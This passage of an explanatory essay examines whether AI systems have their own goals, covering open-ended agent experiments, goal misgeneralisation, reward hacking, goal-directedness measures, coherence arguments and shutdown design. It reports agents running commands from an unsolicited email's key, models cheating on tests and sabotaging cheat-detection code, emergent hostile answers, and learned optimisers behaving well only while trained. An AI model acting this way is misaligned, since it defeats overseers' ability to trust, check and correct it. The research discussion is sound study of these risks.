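Nachkov and colleagues conclude that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because architecture, objectives and environment constrain every system. They are right, but people are constrained too, so being constrained doesn't show whether a system chooses its activities. The repeated number-testing programs are more informative, because they suggest that this model was drawing on familiar exercises and had little ability to judge what would be worth doing next.

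The longest of these experiments, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks with memory, online accounts and a budget. Every call to a language model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would "die". One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another wrote essays and published them as a book.

At first, the agents mostly responded to messages. The standard instructions they had inherited said that they had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues deleted this clause, along with an instruction to stay silent when idle, and described the agents as artificial life in the real world. The agents' self-initiated activity then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new description.

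This seems to conflict with the island result, where removing the persona made no clear difference. But Cloos and colleagues removed an encouragement, whereas Masumori and colleagues also removed a prohibition. A model that readily finds things to do may not need encouragement, but may still stop when its instructions forbid it to do them. No experiment has yet separated the effect of encouragement from that of prohibition.

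An agent without a task from its owners may also accept one from a stranger. One of the OpenLife agents built a small game largely because someone suggested it in a forum comment. Another accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email.

None of the agents earned enough to keep going once its starting money ran out, so Masumori and colleagues began paying a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought the book of essays for $5, the first income that an agent had earned outside any assigned task. The agents struggled partly because websites demand phone numbers and other proof that their users are human. Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that is competent at solving the problems it is given is markedly worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to survive.

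### Whose goals are they?

Nobody asked Agent 12 for a sailboat, so the sailboat was not a human-specified objective, but that doesn't show it was the agent's own goal. The agent's descriptions of itself do little to settle this. Szeider had all six models rate, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience the agent in each run had, and the same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

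One argument that a machine's goals are not its own is that its designers always supply the original drive. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, accept the premise. They hold that any system is set in motion by a goal from a designer or, metaphorically, from nature. Agent 12 drew sailboats because Anthropic had trained a model to respond to prompts and a program kept prompting it.

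But this argument would also rule out animals. Capuchin monkeys, for example, evolved to feel hunger and did not choose it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore distinguish the goals a system starts with from those it develops while pursuing them. A capuchin that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack everything else it finds. This new goal is the monkey's own because it depends on what that monkey has experienced and learned.

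By this standard, Agent 12 has a reasonable claim. It started out identical to the other twelve agents, developed a different pursuit, and avoided climbing at least partly because of a mistaken note it had written. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not yet agents, but suggested that they might become agents if they had individual histories that shaped their actions and goals. The island agents' memory files are a simple version of such a history.

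The standard may be too easy to meet, though. An agent could pick its first activity more or less at random, write it down, and build on the note every hour. Its history would be unique, but it would be hard to say why the outcome should matter to the agent.

Masumori and colleagues draw on a tradition in biology and philosophy about what makes outcomes matter. They use a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009, with three main conditions: individuality, asymmetry and normativity. Roughly, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, it is the active party in dealing with them, and its actions can go well or badly by a standard of its own. On this view, the standard comes from the agent's need to keep itself in existence. A bacterium that runs out of sugar is in danger even if nobody has defined success for it, but Agent 12 faces no comparable danger if the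 sailboat comes out crooked.

The budget in OpenLife was meant to give software this kind of stake. But people wrote the rule that an empty account means death, and people paid when the money ran out. If designers make a system protect its own existence, they have arguably just given it one more objective. A defender could reply that the rule is only a stand-in, and that a machine that had to find its own electricity and spare parts would be in the bacterium's position.

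Even then, self-maintenance might be the wrong test for autonomy. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that single-celled organisms maintain themselves, yet how one reacts to light seems to depend entirely on its species and not on anything it has learned as an individual. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for the kind of autonomy they have in mind. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a hunger striker acts against her own survival for a goal that is clearly her own. A defender of the test can reply that only a living creature, with needs to override, could have formed such a goal. The disagreement is then about where goals must originally come from, and observing what an agent does without a task is unlikely to settle it.

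Totschnig asks for something more demanding, the ability to decide one's own final goal, and argues that a sufficiently general AI may well change that goal as its understanding of the world develops. The usual view is that it never would. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that, on this view, an AI always seeks to maximise its expected utility, a number that measures how well it expects things to go by its goal. Suppose the parcel robot cares only about deliveries. It expects to make 1,000 if it keeps this goal, and 10 if it rewrites itself to care about gardens instead. It judges both futures by its present goal, so it would expect to lose 990 deliveries by changing and gain nothing it currently values.

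Totschnig replies that this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. One possible difficulty is that a goal depends on the concepts used to state it. Suppose the robot's final goal is to get every parcel to its rightful owner, and it then learns that countries define ownership differently and that some cases have no agreed answer. It can't choose the definition that best serves the old goal, because that goal is now unclear. A defender of the usual view would say that the robot is clarifying its goal, not replacing it. That is plausible for small adjustments, but less so if the robot's whole understanding of the world changes.

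A 2022 post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog raises a different objection. It agrees with Totschnig that familiar scenarios of runaway AI project today's narrow systems onto the future, but suggests he may be projecting too, since an AI that critically reconsiders its final goals closely resembles a flattering picture of a human being. People may revise their deepest aims as they learn more because of how human minds happen to work, and a machine could understand the world equally well without doing so. This objection weakens Totschnig's prediction more than his claim that such a change is possible. The island agents don't provide much evidence for either side. Agent 10 cancelled its juggling record when it learned that the record was false, but it was applying its existing aim of juggling properly.

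## Can training produce goals that nobody chose?

The delivery robot that learned to head for lamps was an invented example, but researchers have trained real systems that behave the same way. In the clearest cases, the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted and the system still learned to steer towards something else.

### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent learning to find its way through mazes. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A policy that heads for doors and a policy that heads for anything red both earn 1 in every maze, so the scores don't favour either. The policies behave differently only when the agent meets a blue door and a red box. The door-seeking policy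 still earns 1, while the red-seeking policy goes to the box and earns 0. If training has ended, this score no longer changes the weights.

Rewriting the reward would not help, because giving the agent 1 for reaching a door is already right. The engineers would first have to notice that the agent might be relying on colour, and then add mazes with blue doors to the training set.

The policy the agent learns depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights. It also depends on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect training to favour stand-in goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that the agent achieves more often.

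An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how training can produce a goal that nobody chose. An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

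### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many as it needs.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place, beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level, and then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

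A simple success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A character that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

Even "run to the end" did not describe the goal precisely. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Their training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. The same correct reward had therefore produced two different stand-ins, moving right for the component that chooses actions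 and touching the wall for the critic.

Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which coincidence to remove, and a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner during training. The agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

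### A wrong goal or a wrong reward?

Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in new circumstances has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but behaves in a way consistent with some other goal instead. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

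Their main example is an agent that earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it was accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters substituted a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, even though it could observe its score. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation, and it also led to a lower score, since an agent that stands still usually scores about 0.

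A faulty reward leads to a different problem, which researchers call specification gaming. If the parcel company forgot to deduct points for broken parcels, a robot that threw boxes at doors would earn full marks for doing what the reward specified. The lamp-seeking robot, by contrast, earns nothing when it stops at a lamp with no door beside it. The company could correct the box-throwing robot by rewriting the points table, but it would have to train the lamp-seeking robot in more varied streets.

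An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its training data contains the information it needs to learn the intended one. In another experiment, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Only apples had earned it points, but collecting shields had worked well enough in the short episodes. Training in episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

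An agent can also change its own circumstances. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it usually cut down the whole forest and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. Nobody had altered the environment between training and testing, so an engineer comparing the two would have found no difference to worry about.

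### Does the system want the reward?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against expecting a system trained on reward to end up wanting reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. For example, a parcel robot that was a reward optimiser would hack the program that counts its points rather than deliver a box that earned none.

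Turner's argument is about how reward changes the robot's weights. Suppose the robot reaches 14 Mill Lane and receives 10 points. The learning algorithm shifts the weights so that the calculations that led there have more influence in similar situations. Those calculations concerned kerbs, doors and perhaps lamps. If none concerned points, the update does not create any tendency to seek points.

Training that selects for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every rewarded trip ends at a door, training also selects for reaching doors.

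According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the pseudonymous writer gwern objected to this argument on the grounds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note explaining that the essay addresses methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without planning. A system built to predict the reward of each possible plan and carry out the best one would pursue predicted reward by design.

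Language models also differ from the agents Turner originally had in mind because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, but he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the cheating that developers have seen, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem.

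One commenter replied that the "task" such models pursue is closer to the reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests counts as success. The commenter agreed that OpenAI's model o3 probably would not seize control of its own reward if it could. The two sides therefore disagree more about how dangerous the models' behaviour is than about what the models do. A customer who wanted working software doesn't get it, whether the model was pursuing the reward or only trying to pass the tests.

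### Systems that learn to search

None of these examples requires the system to do much internally. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. It might find a network that is itself an optimiser, such as one that simulates several routes and picks the one it predicts will end at a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the standard it uses to choose between plans its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to perform well in training, not something programmers wrote, so in the maze it could be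 redness. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who pursue aims of their own and sometimes decide to have no children.

Goal misgeneralisation does not require a learned optimiser, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate one. The CoinRun agent may have learned only a large collection of habits that move it to the right. The difference would matter in unfamiliar conditions, where habits tend to fail but a learned optimiser could search for new ways to reach its goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

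If a learned optimiser understood its training and expected its objective to be changed whenever it misbehaved, behaving well for the time being might serve that objective best. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) compares such a system with one that does what its designers intend. Both behave identically in training, so a specification that rewards only good behaviour could produce either. This establishes that such a system is possible, but not how likely it is.

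### Evidence from language models

A language model can pick up an unintended goal from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of working out expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The ten examples were consistent with both the intended goal of asking for whatever is missing and the unintended goal of asking at least one question.

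Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave practically none. In a control experiment, the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, and the wider change did not appear, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

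Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a similar effect from reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the misbehaviour elsewhere, although the model kept cheating.

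In both experiments, an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour kept it from spreading, which suggests that the models learned something about what kind of assistant they were supposed to be. Nobody chose what they learned, but it is not obviously a goal, because a model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time is not reliably working towards any outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for goals in models' stated preferences. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a number to each outcome so that the one with the higher number should be the one chosen. A single scale fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. But forced choices are weak evidence of goals, because a model has to answer even if it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the preferences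 language models express can shift with trivial changes in how a question is presented. Even a model that consistently says it prefers an outcome may do nothing to bring it about.

### Measuring whether a system has a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper measures a system's goal-directedness by how much attributing goals to it helps with that prediction.

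Take a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Someone who assumes no goal gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that the mouse is after cheese can allow for any level of competence and choose the level that best fits its behaviour. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting prediction is 0.8. The measure scores each prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. On average, the cheese-based prediction scores

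0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for the prediction that assumes no goal. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score in the last row reflects the fact that a mouse that never reaches the cheese is as predictable as one that always does, and its record is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

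Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. As the target grew, the measured goal-directedness of optimal agents towards the official reward fell, because more of the possible policies would have done well on it.

The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the observer thinks to include. If the observer never considers lamps, the lamp-seeking robot may get a misleadingly low score. But any system whose actions are fully determined by its situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. The measure also covers only the conditions under which the observer applies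 it, so if doors and lamps coincide in those conditions, it can't show which of them the robot seeks.

Another difficulty is that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, using a text map of the whole grid. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

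Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. They conjecture that this happened because the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency that nobody chose was competing with the goal in the prompt, although it rarely stopped the model from reaching that goal.

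Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It located the goal and the model's own position roughly, but was poor at finding walls. The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct if that map had been accurate. These errors may therefore reflect an inaccurate internal map more than weak pursuit of the goal. The figure probably overstates this, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct, so some mistakes would count as correct even on a bad map.

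Another probe could partly read the model's plans. Just after the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was much weaker further ahead, and even the best version got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the goal or the model's position, its choices changed only if they intervened in all layers at once and at particular points in the text. They leave open whether the information the probes read causes the model's choices.

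Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about goal-directedness to measure. They ask whether a mouse's goal is this cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. Each answer predicts the same behaviour until someone builds a situation in which the predictions differ. If the mouse has a rival, its best move depends on what it expects the rival to do, which depends on what the rival expects, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

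They do not expect looking inside the system to avoid these problems, because very different internal arrangements can produce pursuit of the same goal. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The program did no better than chance. This test was harder than the one used by Arghal and colleagues, whose probes read a single model's activity while it worked on a known task. Still, the result suggests that inspecting weights is unlikely to reveal a goal without knowing what to look for.

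Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They would rather observe behaviour in realistic simulations. But the observer does not decide how well a description fits. However one defines a goal, "runs to the right" predicted where the CoinRun agent would go after the coin moved, and "wants the coin" did not. The more serious practical problem is that observers can test only the descriptions they think of. "Runs to the right" and "runs to the wall" could not be told apart until somebody made a wall that the agent could pass through.

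## Must a very capable system act as if it had one consistent objective?

According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable system will act as if it were pursuing one consistent objective, however it was trained. The argument is based on the system's capability rather than its behaviour, so it does not depend on which goals an observer thinks to test. If it is right, a highly capable system with no goals, or with conflicting ones, is unlikely to exist for long.

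Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences break certain rules of consistency, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that guarantees it a loss.
2. Highly capable systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Highly capable systems will therefore follow the rules.
4. According to a mathematical theorem, any agent that follows the rules acts as if it were maximising its expected utility.

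People who use the argument often add that such an agent will gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

### The theorem

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Suppose the parcel robot assigns a utility of 1 to an on-time delivery, 0.8 to a delivery one day late, and 0 to a lost parcel. A shortcut gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses it, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The safe road always gets the parcel there one day late and has an expected utility of 0.8, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the shortcut.

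In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.
- **Transitivity:** if it values A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it values A at least as much as C.
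- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for every other probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough.

The robot's utilities come from its preferences. If it must choose between a certain late delivery and a gamble with probability p of an on-time delivery and 1 − p of a lost parcel, it gambles when p is close to 1 and accepts the late delivery when p is close to 0. The axioms guarantee a single value of p at which it values the two options equally. If that value is 0.8, a late delivery has utility 0.8 on a scale where a lost parcel has utility 0 and an on-time delivery has utility 1.

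The robot does not have to store or calculate any of these numbers. The theorem applies equally to a robot that acts from a set of habits and to one that runs a learned optimiser, if the preferences shown by its choices satisfy the axioms.

### How to lose three pounds

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a trader a pound to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays a pound to swap A for C, a second to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three pounds poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

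The example makes circular preferences look like a serious defect in a capable agent. But the argument needs a similar case for each axiom, and Bales reports that nobody has found one for continuity. A robot that would rather deliver late than take any risk of injuring a pedestrian violates continuity, because no chance of an on-time delivery is high enough to make it accept a risk of injury. A trader could charge it a penny to remove a 10% risk of injury, or a 1% risk, or a risk of one in a billion. The robot may be too cautious, but it gets something it values for each penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

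### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Completeness is more controversial. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) argued that none of the theorems AI safety writers had cited shows that every agent without a utility function is exploitable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. The "Dutch book" results do, but they concern agents with inconsistent probabilities and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding needless losses to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

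An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it values two pots of ten dollars equally, adding a dollar to one will make it prefer that pot. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

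A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar (A), and the trader offers the album (B) in exchange. The agent has no preference between A and B, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back without the dollar (A−). The agent has no preference between B and A− either, so it may accept again. It now has A−, although it prefers A and could have kept it.

But its preferences didn't force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests it could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A− and keep the album. It loses nothing by doing so, since it doesn't prefer A− to the album.

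The policy never forces the agent to choose something it likes less, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can plan backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Thornley's proof assumes all three. Suppose the agent has given up A and must choose between X and Y, where X is worse than A. The policy rules out X, which goes against the agent's preferences only if Y is worse than X. By transitivity, both options are then worse than A, and an agent that had foreseen this would have kept A.

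Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms, objected in the discussion of the essay. He argued that when the agent is choosing between the album and A−, A is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to care that it was available earlier. He also pointed out that an agent could avoid the trap just as well by having complete preferences. Thornley was willing to grant the point about reasons, but replied that he was predicting what advanced systems will do, not what rationality requires of them. That reply seems right, because the claim under discussion is that capable systems *will* maximise expected utility, and it fails if some of them could avoid losses in another way. But the reply doesn't show that developers are likely to build such systems or that training is likely to produce them.

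Another commenter asked whether the policy makes the agent's preferences complete, because an agent that has turned down A now treats the album as better than A−. Thornley answered that the preferences become complete only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer could detect the gap in its preferences. If the agent chooses the egg over the album and later trades the egg for the album, it presumably prefers neither. If it then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, it can't have valued the egg and the album equally.

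Some commenters thought Thornley's title was wrong. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because people can dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. This commenter considered the coherence theorems real and relevant and completeness a reasonable assumption, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Others answered that completeness can be impractical, since an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to close some gaps in its preferences. Closing them arbitrarily is risky. If the agent tosses a coin to settle each of the three comparisons between A, B and C, two of the eight possible results are circular, so it has a one in four chance of turning harmless gaps into a money pump.

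### Would capable systems avoid every such loss?

Bales accepts that developers will put a great deal of work into making advanced systems competent, and that this will tend to make them less exploitable. But he doubts that it will remove every inconsistency, since successful organisations have survived with theirs. Consider a company board whose three members rank three plans like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
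|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's go in a circle, like those of the agent that lost three pounds. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to prefer Z to X. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite intense competition, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the circle or because voting has other advantages. If the board required unanimity instead, it would have no preference between any two of the plans, so its preferences would have gaps instead of a circle.

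Also, a money pump can harm an agent only if a trader knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Following the axioms doesn't protect an agent from more common ways of losing out, such as fraud, threats and opponents who know the stock market better. Developers may get more from teaching a system about finance than from making its preferences perfectly consistent.

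Consistency also takes computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a city distinguish more than a billion possible situations, and a system can't calculate expected utility over all of them in fine detail. It could use a coarser description or an approximation. Bales therefore thinks the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that advanced systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. One commenter on *There Are No Coherence Theorems* described the standard prediction as the claim that AI systems will be consistent enough that people can't rely on their inconsistency to shut them down.

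It is less clear whether greater intelligence itself brings greater consistency. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come close to satisfying axioms that people violate. This may be because more intelligent agents draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options make 45 pairs to compare, and a thousand make 499,500. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models made more consistent forced choices, though such choices can't reveal a preferential gap.

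### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if every advanced system maximised expected utility, this fact alone would not help anyone predict what a system would do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2018 essay, and Bales agrees. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have got what it wanted each time, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump, because it may value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

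Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent is a perfect maximiser. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates Shah's argument with a creature that twitches on the ground and might want exactly that series of twitches. An engineer could therefore prove that any robot maximises some utility function without learning anything about whether it is safe.

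Predicting what the system will do requires limiting the utility functions it might have. Bales gives the example of a system that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, at any time or place. Such a system would plausibly benefit from staying in operation and acquiring more computers. This conclusion depends on an assumption about the system's values that does not follow from the axioms.

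### Pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be consistent, but denies that this makes the argument useless, because she is interested in which behaviours are likely. An observer may be able to invent preferences that make a system look consistent even if its real preferences conflict.

She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is defeating its own aims and has a reason to change how it weighs them against each other, though it may instead have wanted this exact sequence.

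Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: an agent might correct its own conflicting preferences, its designers or a selection process might correct them, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. She expects the result to look like a less wasteful version of the original agent. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate in between, and is unlikely to come to value some intricate sequence of trades. Because it no longer works against itself, it will tend to pursue its aims more forcefully. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour.

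This reply is plausible for systems that already have something like preferences. Grace admits she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the argument may not apply to a system that only has tendencies to behave in certain ways. If the CoinRun agent is just a collection of habits that move it to the right, it has no conflict to notice and resolve. Its developers might still replace it because it wastes their money, but then the pressure comes from their preferences.

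### Consistent in pursuit of what?

Recent work on shutting systems down treats the axioms partly as a design choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over a system's other tasks. The system would first compare its options by whether they obey the instruction and consider its other tasks only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No number of deliveries could compensate for evading a shutdown. This deliberately breaks the continuity axiom, but money pumps give the designers no reason to avoid that. The designers would have to define the priority carefully, because if it also covered the risk of missing some future instruction, the parcel robot might give up all its deliveries to reduce that risk slightly.

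A system that satisfies all four axioms will not necessarily resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that a theorem about an agent's preferences before a shutdown request doesn't cover what happens after one. The request is new information, and should make the agent more confident that a rare catastrophe is possible. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is also likely to care whether it evades their orders. An agent that cares little about people's preferences could be just as consistent in its own, but would have less reason to comply.

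The axioms also place no condition on where an objective comes from. Suppose one parcel robot gains 1 unit of utility for every parcel delivered and another gains 1 for every lamp reached. The company chose the first robot's objective, and nobody chose the second's. Both robots can still satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and neither will lose three pounds to a trader. Making the second robot more consistent would make it better at reaching lamps but would not give it the company's objective.

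## Can a useful system predict and answer without pursuing goals?

A money pump works only on an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. A system that forecasts rain or finds a route may have no such preferences. If developers could make such systems capable enough, people could get much of what they want from AI without building anything that pursues its own goals.

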